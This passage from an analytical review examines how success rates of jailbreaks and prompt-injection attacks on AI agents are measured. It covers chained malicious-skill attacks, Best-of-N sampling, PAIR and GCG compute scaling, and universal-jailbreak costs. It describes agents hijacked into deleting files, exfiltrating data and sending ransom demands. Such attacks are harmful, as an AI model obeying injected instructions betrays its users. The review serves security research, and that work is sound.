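(73.5 − 0.4 × 56 − 0.3 × 70) / 0.3 ≈ 100.3%.

The overall figure seems instead to be the midpoint between 59% for attacks aimed at the language model and 87.98% for attacks on the surrounding software. It gives the two categories equal weight, however many attacks each contained, so it can't be used to check the tier results.

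### How a five-step chain could reach 95%

The study reports that five-step chained attacks, the longest tested, succeeded 91–96% of the time. For models on Microsoft's Azure cloud with function calling, the ASR rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. The increase was smallest for models on Amazon's AWS with MCP, from 51% to 91%.

A longer chain has more places to fail, so one would expect the opposite. Gasmi and colleagues' own formula for a chain of k steps multiplies the success rates of the steps:

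ASR of chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If every step worked 35% of the time, five in a row would succeed 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.5% of the time.

The later steps could be much easier than the first because the agent is already compromised when they begin, but the chain still can't succeed more often than its first step. If the first step works 35% of the time, the chain succeeds at most 35% of the time, even if the other four steps never fail. An ASR of 95% requires the first step to work at least 95% of the time and the five steps to average about 99%.

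The reported figures look much more like the chance that at least one of the five steps succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, the formula for repeated attempts.

| | Azure, function calling | AWS, MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ASR, one step | 35% | 51% |
| Five such steps, all must succeed | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Five such steps, one success is enough | 88% | 97% |
| Reported ASR, five steps | 95% | 91% |
| Reported refusal rate, five steps | 32% | 33% |

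One possible explanation is therefore that the judge used a looser success criterion, counting a chain as successful if the agent complied at any step. The match isn't exact, but the steps surely differ in difficulty and aren't independent.

The refusal rates support the same conclusion. For the Azure models, 95% of five-step chains succeeded and the agent refused 32%. These rates add up to 127%, so at least 27% of the chains must count as both successes and refusals. In a strict chain, a refusal that stops one step also stops the chain. The two rates add up to only 85% for one-step attacks, so they must overlap only in longer chains, where an agent can refuse one step and comply with another. The total could also exceed 100% because an agent carries out an action and then refuses in words, or because the two rates have different denominators.

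Conditional scoring could also produce the same numbers. A tester may start the fifth step from a state in which the first four have already succeeded, perhaps because the test harness simulates them. A 95% success rate in those trials would estimate only p₅, one factor in the chain's ASR.

Alternatively, the long chains may have used different scenarios, with stronger openings. The one-step rate for Azure was 35%, while simple attacks under function calling, which also use one technique on one surface, had a rate of 56% (a figure that includes AWS). This gap hints that the scenarios differed. A longer chain may also assume an attacker with more access. Some of the study's techniques intercept a tool call and change its parameters after the model has chosen them, or alter the final response on its way to the user. These steps can succeed without fooling the model, and a path through every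 component offers more opportunities for them.

To let readers distinguish these explanations, the paper would have to report how many chains there were of each length, what final outcome counted as success, and where each failed chain stopped. Readers would also need to know whether later steps started from a real or a simulated compromise, and whether short and long chains pursued the same goals. The judge's agreement with human experts doesn't help, because both could have applied the same loose criterion. Gasmi and colleagues say that their code and experimental materials are public, so an outsider might be able to rescore the chains if the materials include the full records.

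Until someone does, the 91–96% figure is weak evidence that an attacker can carry a plan through five components. It may mean only that an attacker who tries five things usually gets one of them to work.

### Diverting an agent and completing the attacker's goal

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, avoids this ambiguity by scoring each attack twice. It tests agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The user asks for something easy, such as a comment on a post. The attacker, who can only add ordinary posts, issues and comments, tries to make the agent do something else, such as delete a project or change the user's email address.

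The first score, called intermediate ASR, counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task. GPT-4o decides this by reading the agent's reasoning and actions. The second, end-to-end ASR, requires the attacker's goal to be complete, and a fixed rule checks the final state of the website. Across 84 tests per agent, with some defence against injection in place each time, the two scores were far apart:

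| Agent's model | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |

Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the attacks mostly fail because realistic goals take several actions, and the agent has to complete all of them without making a mistake or returning to the user's task. They call this "security through incompetence". When they labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one setup, they found that the agent started to follow the attacker's instructions in nearly half of the attacks. In some of these cases it then went back to the user's task, and in others it clicked on irrelevant parts of the page while apparently still trying to obey the attacker.

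Two attacks can rank differently on the two scores. Evtimov and colleagues compared plain-text injections with injections that hid the malicious instruction inside a link. The hidden version diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81.0% of the time but never completed the attacker's goal, while plain text diverted it 26.2% of the time and completed the goal 7.1% of the time. Claude worked from screenshots, so it may have followed the link without seeing the whole instruction. For GPT-4o, the hidden version did better on both scores.

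The choice of score matters most for long chains. Each extra step gives the attack another chance to divert the agent, which raises intermediate ASR, but also another chance to break down, which lowers end-to-end ASR. An attack with five independent steps that each succeed 35% of the time would have an intermediate ASR of 88% and an end-to-end ASR of 0.5%. Depending on the score used, a tester would conclude either that complexity defeats guardrails or that long attacks hardly ever work.

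Researchers still differ on what counts as a successful attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) used WASP to test a defence and counted every diversion as a success for the attacker. This is sensible for a defence that blocks all the attacks, since an agent that is never diverted can't complete the attacker's goal, but it would greatly exaggerate the harm done to an undefended agent. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review, lists two attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. One gets the information stored 95% of the time and leads to a harmful action 70% of the time, and the other manages 98% and 60%. The gap is smaller than in WASP, but a reader who saw only the storage rates would still overestimate both attacks.

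Incompetence also protects agents only temporarily. The most capable agent in the WASP table, o1, completed the attacker's goal far more often than the others. Better attacks also raise completion rates. *MUZZLE* (2026) searched for injections automatically and reached an end-to-end ASR of 86.7%, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed templates on the same objectives. The comparison favours MUZZLE because it covers only objectives for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. Still, it suggests that WASP's low completion rates were partly due to weak attacks.

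### When a chain beats a shortcut

None of this means that adding steps must hurt the attacker. The product rule limits a chain to the success rate of its own first step, but there may be no single step that reaches the same goal as easily. If a direct attack succeeds with probability q, a chain of k steps with probability p each does better whenever

pᵏ > q.

To match a direct attack that works 17.4% of the time, for instance, each step of a two-step chain must succeed about 42% of the time, and each step of a five-step chain about 70%.

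An intermediate step can make the harmful action look like part of the job. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, gives the example of an agent adding an event to a calendar. An injected instruction to send an email is unrelated to that task, so the agent may ignore it. If the attacker first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, sending an email seems a natural next step. Jiang and colleagues report that defences designed for single-turn attacks often fail against attacks that build up in this way.

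*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether chaining itself helps. The attacks use "skills", packages of instructions that agents can load for particular tasks and that users often download from public collections. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some files and wants the originals kept. One malicious skill has the agent write a progress note that correctly lists the summary as finished but falsely lists an original as approved for deletion. A later skill tells the agent to act on the note.

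Dong and colleagues tried to produce four kinds of unwanted action, including deleting a file and sending data outside the task. An attack counted only if the action actually happened. On GPT-5.4, they compared the chain with a version that merged the workflow into one skill and with a direct injection:

| Attack on GPT-5.4 | Successes out of 115 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 97 | 84.3% |
| Same workflow merged into one skill | 20 | 17.4% |
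| Direct injection | 4 | 3.5% |

The three rows use the same task, goal and success check, which makes this comparison much stronger evidence than the tiers in Gasmi and colleagues' study. Across six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5, the chains succeeded end to end in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%), so incompetence no longer protects agents much against goals of this size.

Dong and colleagues revised each chain after trial runs showed where it failed, focusing on the handoff between skills. Some of the 67-point difference between the chain and the merged version may come from this extra tuning.

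They also explain why an agent that relies on its own notes is in trouble. Let FA be the probability that it allows a forbidden action, and FD the probability that it refuses a permitted one. If it decides using only what it can see when it reads the note, then

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV (total variation distance) measures how differently the evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. A note saying that the summary is finished and the original can go might look the same whether or not the user wanted the original kept. TV is then 0, and the agent can avoid every forbidden deletion only by refusing every permitted one as well.

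To defend against the chained attack, Dong and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check the notes against the original request. The chain's ASR fell from 84.3% to 59.1%. But the agent's score on harmless tasks that used ordinary skills also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%, a large loss for a defence that still let most of the attacks through.

Collections of successful long attacks are less useful for this question. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) gathered 479 staged attacks on commercial agents, of which 87% took three or more steps. It kept only attacks that worked, so it shows that long attacks are feasible but gives no success rate for any length. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages. It has the same limitation because failed attacks are rarely reported.

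### New attacks in NIST's hijacking tests

An attack can also become much more effective without getting longer. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack and banking. The success rates are end-to-end, meaning that an attack counted as successful if the agent completed the malicious task.

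The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks well, and the strongest had an ASR of 11%. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in the office environment and tested them on others, which guards against attacks that work only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

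The 70-point increase came from fitting the attack to the target. A suite that put the old attacks in its easy tier and the new ones in its difficult tier would show attack success rising steeply with complexity, although the main difference might be that developers had already trained their models against the old attacks. *ceLLMate* (2025) similarly criticises WASP because its fixed attacks have become too weak to challenge defences much.

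The complexity of the attacker's goal had a different effect. CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, for which the average ASR rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked more often than average, but the longest task had a low success rate. It required the agent to email the five largest files in the user's cloud storage to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send a ransom demand. CAISI warns against dismissing this task because of its low rate, since a single success would do far more damage than an unwanted but harmless email.

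A later public competition tested newer agents against people looking for new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and hijacked every model at least once. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. Attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was much less common.

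## Repeated attempts and attacker compute

An attacker can make up for a weak method by trying more often. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. A tester who saw only the final figure couldn't tell this attack from a sophisticated one that works 64% of the time on the first try.

Real attacks usually gain less from repetition than the formula predicts. For instance, the success rate of CAISI's hijacking attacks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, where the formula predicts nearly 100%.

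### Why the average climbs slowly

The average climbs slowly because some requests are much easier to break than others. Suppose that 20 requests out of 100 have a 9% chance of breaking on each attempt and the other 80 have a 0.25% chance. The average is still 2%. After k attempts at every request, the expected ASR is

ASR(k) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.91^k) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9975^k).

| Attempts per request | All requests at 2% | Two groups averaging 2% |
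|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 14% |
| 50 | 64% | 29% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 77% |

By the 50th attempt, the attacker has broken almost all the easy requests and about 12% of the hard ones, so the next attempt at an unbroken request has only about a 0.27% chance of success. When the chance of success per attempt, p, varies between requests, more requests remain unbroken after k attempts than if every request had the average p. This is because the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so requests with a below-average p add more failures than the easier requests remove.

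With only two groups, the failures that remain eventually shrink by a steady 0.25% per attempt, which is an exponential decline. A real set may also contain requests with a p very close to zero, and these slow the average further. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the expected share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1).

That leaves 10% of requests unbroken after nine attempts and 5% after 19, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the last. The unbroken share follows a power law, although each request still follows the exponential formula.

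Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For large k, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The hardest requests therefore determine the shape of the curve.

### The Best-of-N curve

Schaeffer and colleagues were explaining a pattern in the results of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). A Best-of-N attack makes small random changes to a request, such as odd capitalisation or scrambled letters, and sends up to N versions, stopping when one gets a harmful reply. On 159 HarmBench requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 0.6% for a single plain request, 41% for 100 altered versions and 78% for 10,000. GPT-4o had an ASR of 89% for 10,000 versions.

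Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with the power law

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) is close to the failure rate. Claude's figures at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts reduce −log(ASR) by a little under half. The same curve would give an ASR of about 62% at 1,000 attempts. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final ASRs with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs.

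Both the number of attempts and the random changes to the prompt mattered. On three models, 500 altered prompts succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 copies of the plain request. At a temperature of zero, where a model's wording hardly varies, repeating the plain request barely helped.

A better technique can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The number of attempts needed for a 74% ASR on Claude fell from 6,000 to 274. Each prompt is much longer, however, so the total computation falls by a smaller factor.

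Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded on every request to this model within the limit, so there was no tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise in the average.

### Predicting large budgets from small tests

A company may want to estimate the attack success rate (ASR) at 10,000 attempts without making them all. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the success probabilities of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 samples, its method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, versus 12.04 for a baseline.

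The prediction depends on that assumption. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a later Best-of-N study, found that attacks succeeded on nearly every draw for some requests but only rarely for a long tail of others. A single Beta distribution couldn't represent both groups.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent of the power law isn't constant. If the success probabilities are roughly log-normal, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts. In Biroli's data it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. For both AI models tested, a statistical model fitted to at most 100 attempts predicted the results up to 10,000 attempts better than the method of Feng and colleagues. A rising exponent would explain why some of the 2024 forecasts were too low.

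Those experiments used small open models and mostly added random noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt, which a user of a closed service can't do. Biroli found the same structure when changing characters in the prompt, but hasn't tested it on frontier models.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, but a human audit of one model's replies found that only about 14% of the flagged ones were harmful. That implies the judge wrongly flagged about 3.8% of all replies. If these errors were independent and spread evenly over the requests, 50 attempts at a request would produce at least one false success about 85% of the time, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reviewing every apparent jailbreak by hand, a check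 missing from automated suites that stop at the first "success".

### Adding text to the request

Repeated attempts become much more effective when the attacker also uses a stronger prompt. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) compare plain requests with requests that include text designed to weaken refusals. They call adding this text prompt injection, though the attacker puts it in their own request rather than hiding it in something an agent reads.

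They claim that the share of unbroken requests falls as a power of the number of attempts without the added text, and exponentially with it. They describe this as a change from polynomial to exponential growth in attack success rate, but that rate can't grow exponentially for long because it is capped at 100%.

Their basic model has two assumptions. The first is that repeated replies to the same request are independent. The second concerns P, the probability that a reply is safe, which varies between requests. P has a maximum, p̂, and the share of requests within a small fraction ε of that maximum is roughly proportional to ε^ν. For a large number of attempts k, these assumptions give

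share still unbroken ≈ C × k^(−ν) × p̂^k,

where C is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, p̂ is 1 and the last factor disappears, leaving a power law. If even the safest request sometimes fails, p̂ is below 1 and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a GCG string added, p̂ was about 0.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Since 0.9^50 is about 0.005, even the safest request would be very unlikely to survive 50 attempts.

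Halder and colleagues also show how a physical system could produce both regimes. They represent a reply as a string of +1s and −1s in a spin glass, a disordered magnet whose likely states form clusters. One cluster counts as unsafe, and the added text acts as a magnetic field that pulls replies towards that cluster. The result is a power law when the field is weak and an exponential when it is strong. The model shows that their assumptions can arise from a simple mechanism, but it isn't evidence that language models work like magnets.

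The experiments on real models added either a GCG string or text from AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The results were broadly similar for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Results for a stronger OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack. In a June 2026 summary, Halder and colleagues conclude that the form of the curve depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. They didn't test separate defences such as filters.

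Biroli objects that any finite set of requests will eventually produce an exponential curve. The two-group example does so once only the hard group is left. With 400 requests to a small Qwen model, the curve became exponential after about 100 attempts according to one judge. Biroli's model predicts that this would take about 20,000 attempts with a stricter judge. Larger sets of requests also delayed the change, so when it appears depends partly on the benchmark.

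The objection weakens the case for two separate laws more than it weakens the practical result. On the same benchmark, the added text made even the hardest requests fairly easy to break. A larger benchmark might contain requests that stay hard to break even with the added text. But if an attacker can raise p on a hard request from 0.01% to 10%, the expected number of attempts falls from 10,000 to 10.

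### Putting different attacks on the same scale

Counting attempts gives each one equal weight, even though attempts differ greatly in how much compute they use. A GCG step may run the target on more than a hundred candidate strings, while a template attack runs it once. FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations performed, provide a common unit. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens (pieces of text) takes about 2NL FLOPs.

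*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses this unit to compare GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and Best-of-N on 200 harmful goals. It counts the computation used by the target and by any attacker model. Its measure of success, called ASR, is a mean harmfulness score from 1 to 10 given by GPT-5, not the percentage of attacks that succeed.

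All four attacks improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues fitted each curve with

score(B) = a + b × (1 − e^(−cB)),

where B is the computation spent, a is the starting score, a + b is the ceiling and c is the speed of approach. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with computation in TFLOPs (trillions of operations):

| Attack | Starting score | Ceiling | TFLOPs for 95% of the improvement | Ceiling for relevance |
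|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9.11 | 9.80 | 6,012 | 3.86 |
| AutoDAN | 7.17 | 8.92 | 12,307 | 3.00 |
| Best-of-N | 3.79 | 8.83 | 5,715 | 5.38 |
| GCG | 3.19 | 5.16 | 13,923 | 1.46 |

PAIR was the most efficient on the harmfulness score. The 95% column measures how fast an attack approaches its own ceiling, so it can mislead when used to compare attacks. Best-of-N levels off sooner than AutoDAN but starts much lower. By the fitted curves, AutoDAN reaches a score of 8 after about 2,600 TFLOPs and Best-of-N after about 3,400, while PAIR starts above 8 and GCG never reaches it.

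The relevance score, from 0 to 10, measures how closely the reply matches the harmful content the attacker wanted. Best-of-N reaches the highest scores. Its small changes leave the original request intact, so the replies tend to stay on topic. PAIR rewrites the request and may drift towards a version that is easier to get answered. An attacker who wanted specific instructions might therefore prefer Best-of-N, even though it looks less efficient on the main score.

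GCG might have done badly because it aims for a fixed opening to the reply, while PAIR's attacker model is given a goal in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving PAIR the same fixed target as GCG. PAIR's ceiling was still 8.60, so the difference in goals explains only part of its lead.

### Reporting the effort needed for a break

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) proposes reporting how much computation an attack needs instead of its ASR at a single budget. It compares a model that complies on the first attempt with one that complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second takes ten times as many attempts to break.

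The proposal borrows the idea of a work factor from computer security, where a system can count as secure if breaking it takes more resources than an attacker would commit. It plots, for each compute budget, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation used per request. Computation on a request stops at the first success. The main measure is the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests, or infinity if it never does.

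They tested templates, PAIR and GCG with up to ten queries per HarmBench request. Each template attempt picked one of eight known disguises at random. The table gives the TFLOPs needed to break half the requests, with the ASR after ten queries in brackets, for five of the models:

| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
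| Tulu 3 8B, DPO stage | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521.2 (52%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Never (36%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

PyRIT puts templates in its easy tier and PAIR in its difficult tier. On all nine models tested with both attacks, templates needed less computation than PAIR to succeed on half the requests. On three of those models, PAIR still had the higher ASR after ten queries.

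The last two rows show that extra safety training made templates and PAIR require somewhat more compute but made GCG far more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and left the model exposed to strings that look like nonsense. A single score for "attack resistance" would hide these opposite changes.

"Never" means only that GCG didn't break half the requests within ten steps. Ten steps is a very short version of the attack, since the GCG experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues discussed ran for 500.

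Another finding depends on what counts as the attacker's compute. Going from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B increased the compute needed for GCG about 20 times, but for templates only 2.8 times. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models give little protection against low-compute attacks. However, the total includes an 8B-parameter judge that reads every reply. By their formula, the 0.5B model uses at most about 0.3 TFLOPs to write a reply, so most of the 8.2 TFLOP total must come from the judge. The judge uses about the same compute whichever model is under attack, which hides much of the increase in the target's own compute. If the attacker read the replies instead of using a judge, the relative increase would be much larger.

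The absolute figures also need checking. Ehghaghi and colleagues say the judge reads 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per verdict, which by their formula would take about 29 to 35 TFLOPs. One verdict would therefore take more compute than the reported total for templates on either Qwen2.5 model in the table.

### Tiers with unequal budgets

Tiers such as PyRIT's give difficult attacks more queries than easy ones, which can by itself create a gap in ASR. Suppose easy attacks get one query each and have an ASR of 2%, while difficult attacks get 50 queries each and have an ASR of 40%. Sending the easy attack 50 times would raise its ASR to 29% in the two-group example, and to 64% if all requests were equally hard. The 40% lies between these figures, so the whole gap could come from the extra queries.

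This problem affects tests of recent models too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an ASR of 5.02% for tree search on Claude Fable 5, compared with 0.42% for a single persuasive prompt. If each whole search counts as one attempt, about 12 independent persuasive prompts would match tree search's ASR. On Fable 5.1, persuasion had an ASR of 7.63%, within about a point of tree search, and two independent tries would overtake it. Differences between requests would raise the number of prompts needed in both cases, but a tree search can easily use more queries than that.

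PAIR's rewriting seems to matter more than its repeated attempts, because its fitted score in the study by Wang and colleagues was already 9.11 at the start of its curve, far above the 3.79 for Best-of-N. By contrast, Wang and colleagues cite research showing that multi-turn jailbreaks can largely be reduced to repeated sampling.

A fair comparison would give the easy attack as many queries as the difficult one and vary its wording each time, because sending identical copies would understate what a persistent attacker could do with it. For the four instruction-tuned models in Biroli's study, the fitted values imply that repeating the same altered prompt brings diminishing returns after 2 to 15 replies.

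The right unit for the budget depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware is limited mainly by computation, so FLOPs are a sensible measure. Someone attacking a closed service doesn't supply the target's computation, but may lose their account after too many suspicious queries. For that attacker, a search that needs 20 queries could be better than a template that needs 200, even if the search uses more FLOPs.

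## Skill, time and money needed to break a model

A skilled attacker may need only a few queries where an unskilled one needs hundreds. Skill is hard to measure in people, so Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They measured each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and paired 22 attackers with 29 targets, for more than 600 combinations. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques.

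Models with safety training often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Each pair then worked through 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. A pair's ASR is the success rate of its most successful attack.

An attacker's average ASR rose almost linearly with its exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). The link was strongest for social-science subjects such as psychology, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a hint that good attackers rely on persuasion. This evidence is only suggestive, because stronger models score higher on nearly everything and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test persuasion.

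How well a "difficult" attack works depends on which model carries it out, and tier labels omit this. With the same number of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute its strong original results to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. Cisco's study of open-weight models used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker, so its 64% multi-turn ASR might have been higher with a better one.

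### The gap between attacker and target

The target's ability matters too. Let a and t be the exam scores of the attacker and the target, written as proportions. Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker's is higher. For each target, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

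ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k × gap + b))).

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets the ASR when the two models are equally able. The median curve has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, this curve gives an ASR of 60% against a target that scores 45%, 31% against a target that scores the same, and 9% against a target that scores 80%.

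A curve fitted to the Qwen 2.5 models also came close to the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, which the researchers had held back as a test. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, and they excluded the four when reporting how well a target's ability predicts its worst-case ASR (R² = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit). A developer can evidently make a model much more robust without making it more capable.

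### Whether human attackers will fall behind

If attacks succeed less often as targets become more capable relative to attackers, an attacker of fixed ability should become less effective with each new generation of models. Panfilov and colleagues forecast this for human red teamers, whom they represent as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. On the median curve, this attacker would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 49% against a target that scores 85%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%.

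The forecast depends heavily on the assumed score. Few people could score 89.8% on an exam that covers so many subjects, and a person can be good at jailbreaking without being able to. With a score of 60%, the predicted ASR against the 85% target falls from 49% to 4%. Small differences between scores near 100% also have a large effect, because the gap magnifies them. If even 2% of the exam's official answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly can't score 99%.

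Data from human attackers give the forecast little support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' scores on GPQA, another hard exam, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition probably covered a narrower range of models than the 2025 study, which alone would lower the figure. But newer models tend to have more safety training as well as more capability, so safety training may explain some of the strong relationship in the 2025 study.

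Real attackers also reuse a trick that worked on one request when they make the next, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, and they can use the latest open-weight model as an assistant. The study found that stronger models make better attackers, which implies that a person with such an assistant becomes more dangerous as open-weight models improve.

### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute has nevertheless found some newer systems much harder to break. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for a model released six months later.

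In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) attributes the improvement mainly to investment by developers, such as separate classifiers that watch for harmful exchanges. The improvement looks like what was forecast, but this is a different cause. In one example, the team needed about five hours to break a model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break the same model on other harmful requests. Because the model was the same, its general ability can't explain the difference. Times also varied among recent models from different developers, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

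Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure is an example. The team broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, so that time excludes the work of inventing it. Breaking the later model took seven hours and required the team to invent a new attack. If someone had already published that attack, breaking the same model might have taken a few minutes.

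The two models would have looked equally unsafe by attack success rate (ASR), because both jailbreaks worked about equally well once the experts had found them. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the time needed to find one is more informative than whether an attack eventually succeeded.

### How FAR.AI prices a break

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests random combinations of 67 known techniques and measures effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by FAR.AI in July, reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is one that passes the leaderboard's 75% mark in at least one area of misuse.

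The exact figures that Timm and colleagues give, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, appear to be the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker picks combinations at random and tries each on eight requests. A combination that works on at least four goes on to a full test with 103 requests, and the attacker stops when a combination passes. The full test's sample size was calculated to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and a 20% chance of missing the stronger one.

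The expected cost is

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (n / W) × d,

where c is the average price of a query and s is the share of combinations that pass the short test. Of n combinations, W are expected to pass both tests. The factor d raises the price when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, since ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten separate tricks.

The price of a break depends partly on how efficiently the attacker searches. Suppose a query costs two cents, 5% of combinations pass the short test, one in 100 passes both, and there are no near-copies. The attacker then sends about 13 queries per combination and tries 100 combinations, which costs about $26. Running the full test on every combination would cost $206. In Timm and colleagues' own estimates, removing the short test raised the median price across the five areas from $164 to $925 for Grok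 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini.

With the short test, these were the estimates for each area:

| Area of misuse | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

By this measure, Gemini costs more than $300 to break in every area. The two measures also differ on Grok's weakest area. FAR.AI's announcement lists it as cyber, at $24, but cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where the table has a price for Grok. This could be because many of the successful cyber attacks were near-copies, which only the second measure corrects for. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

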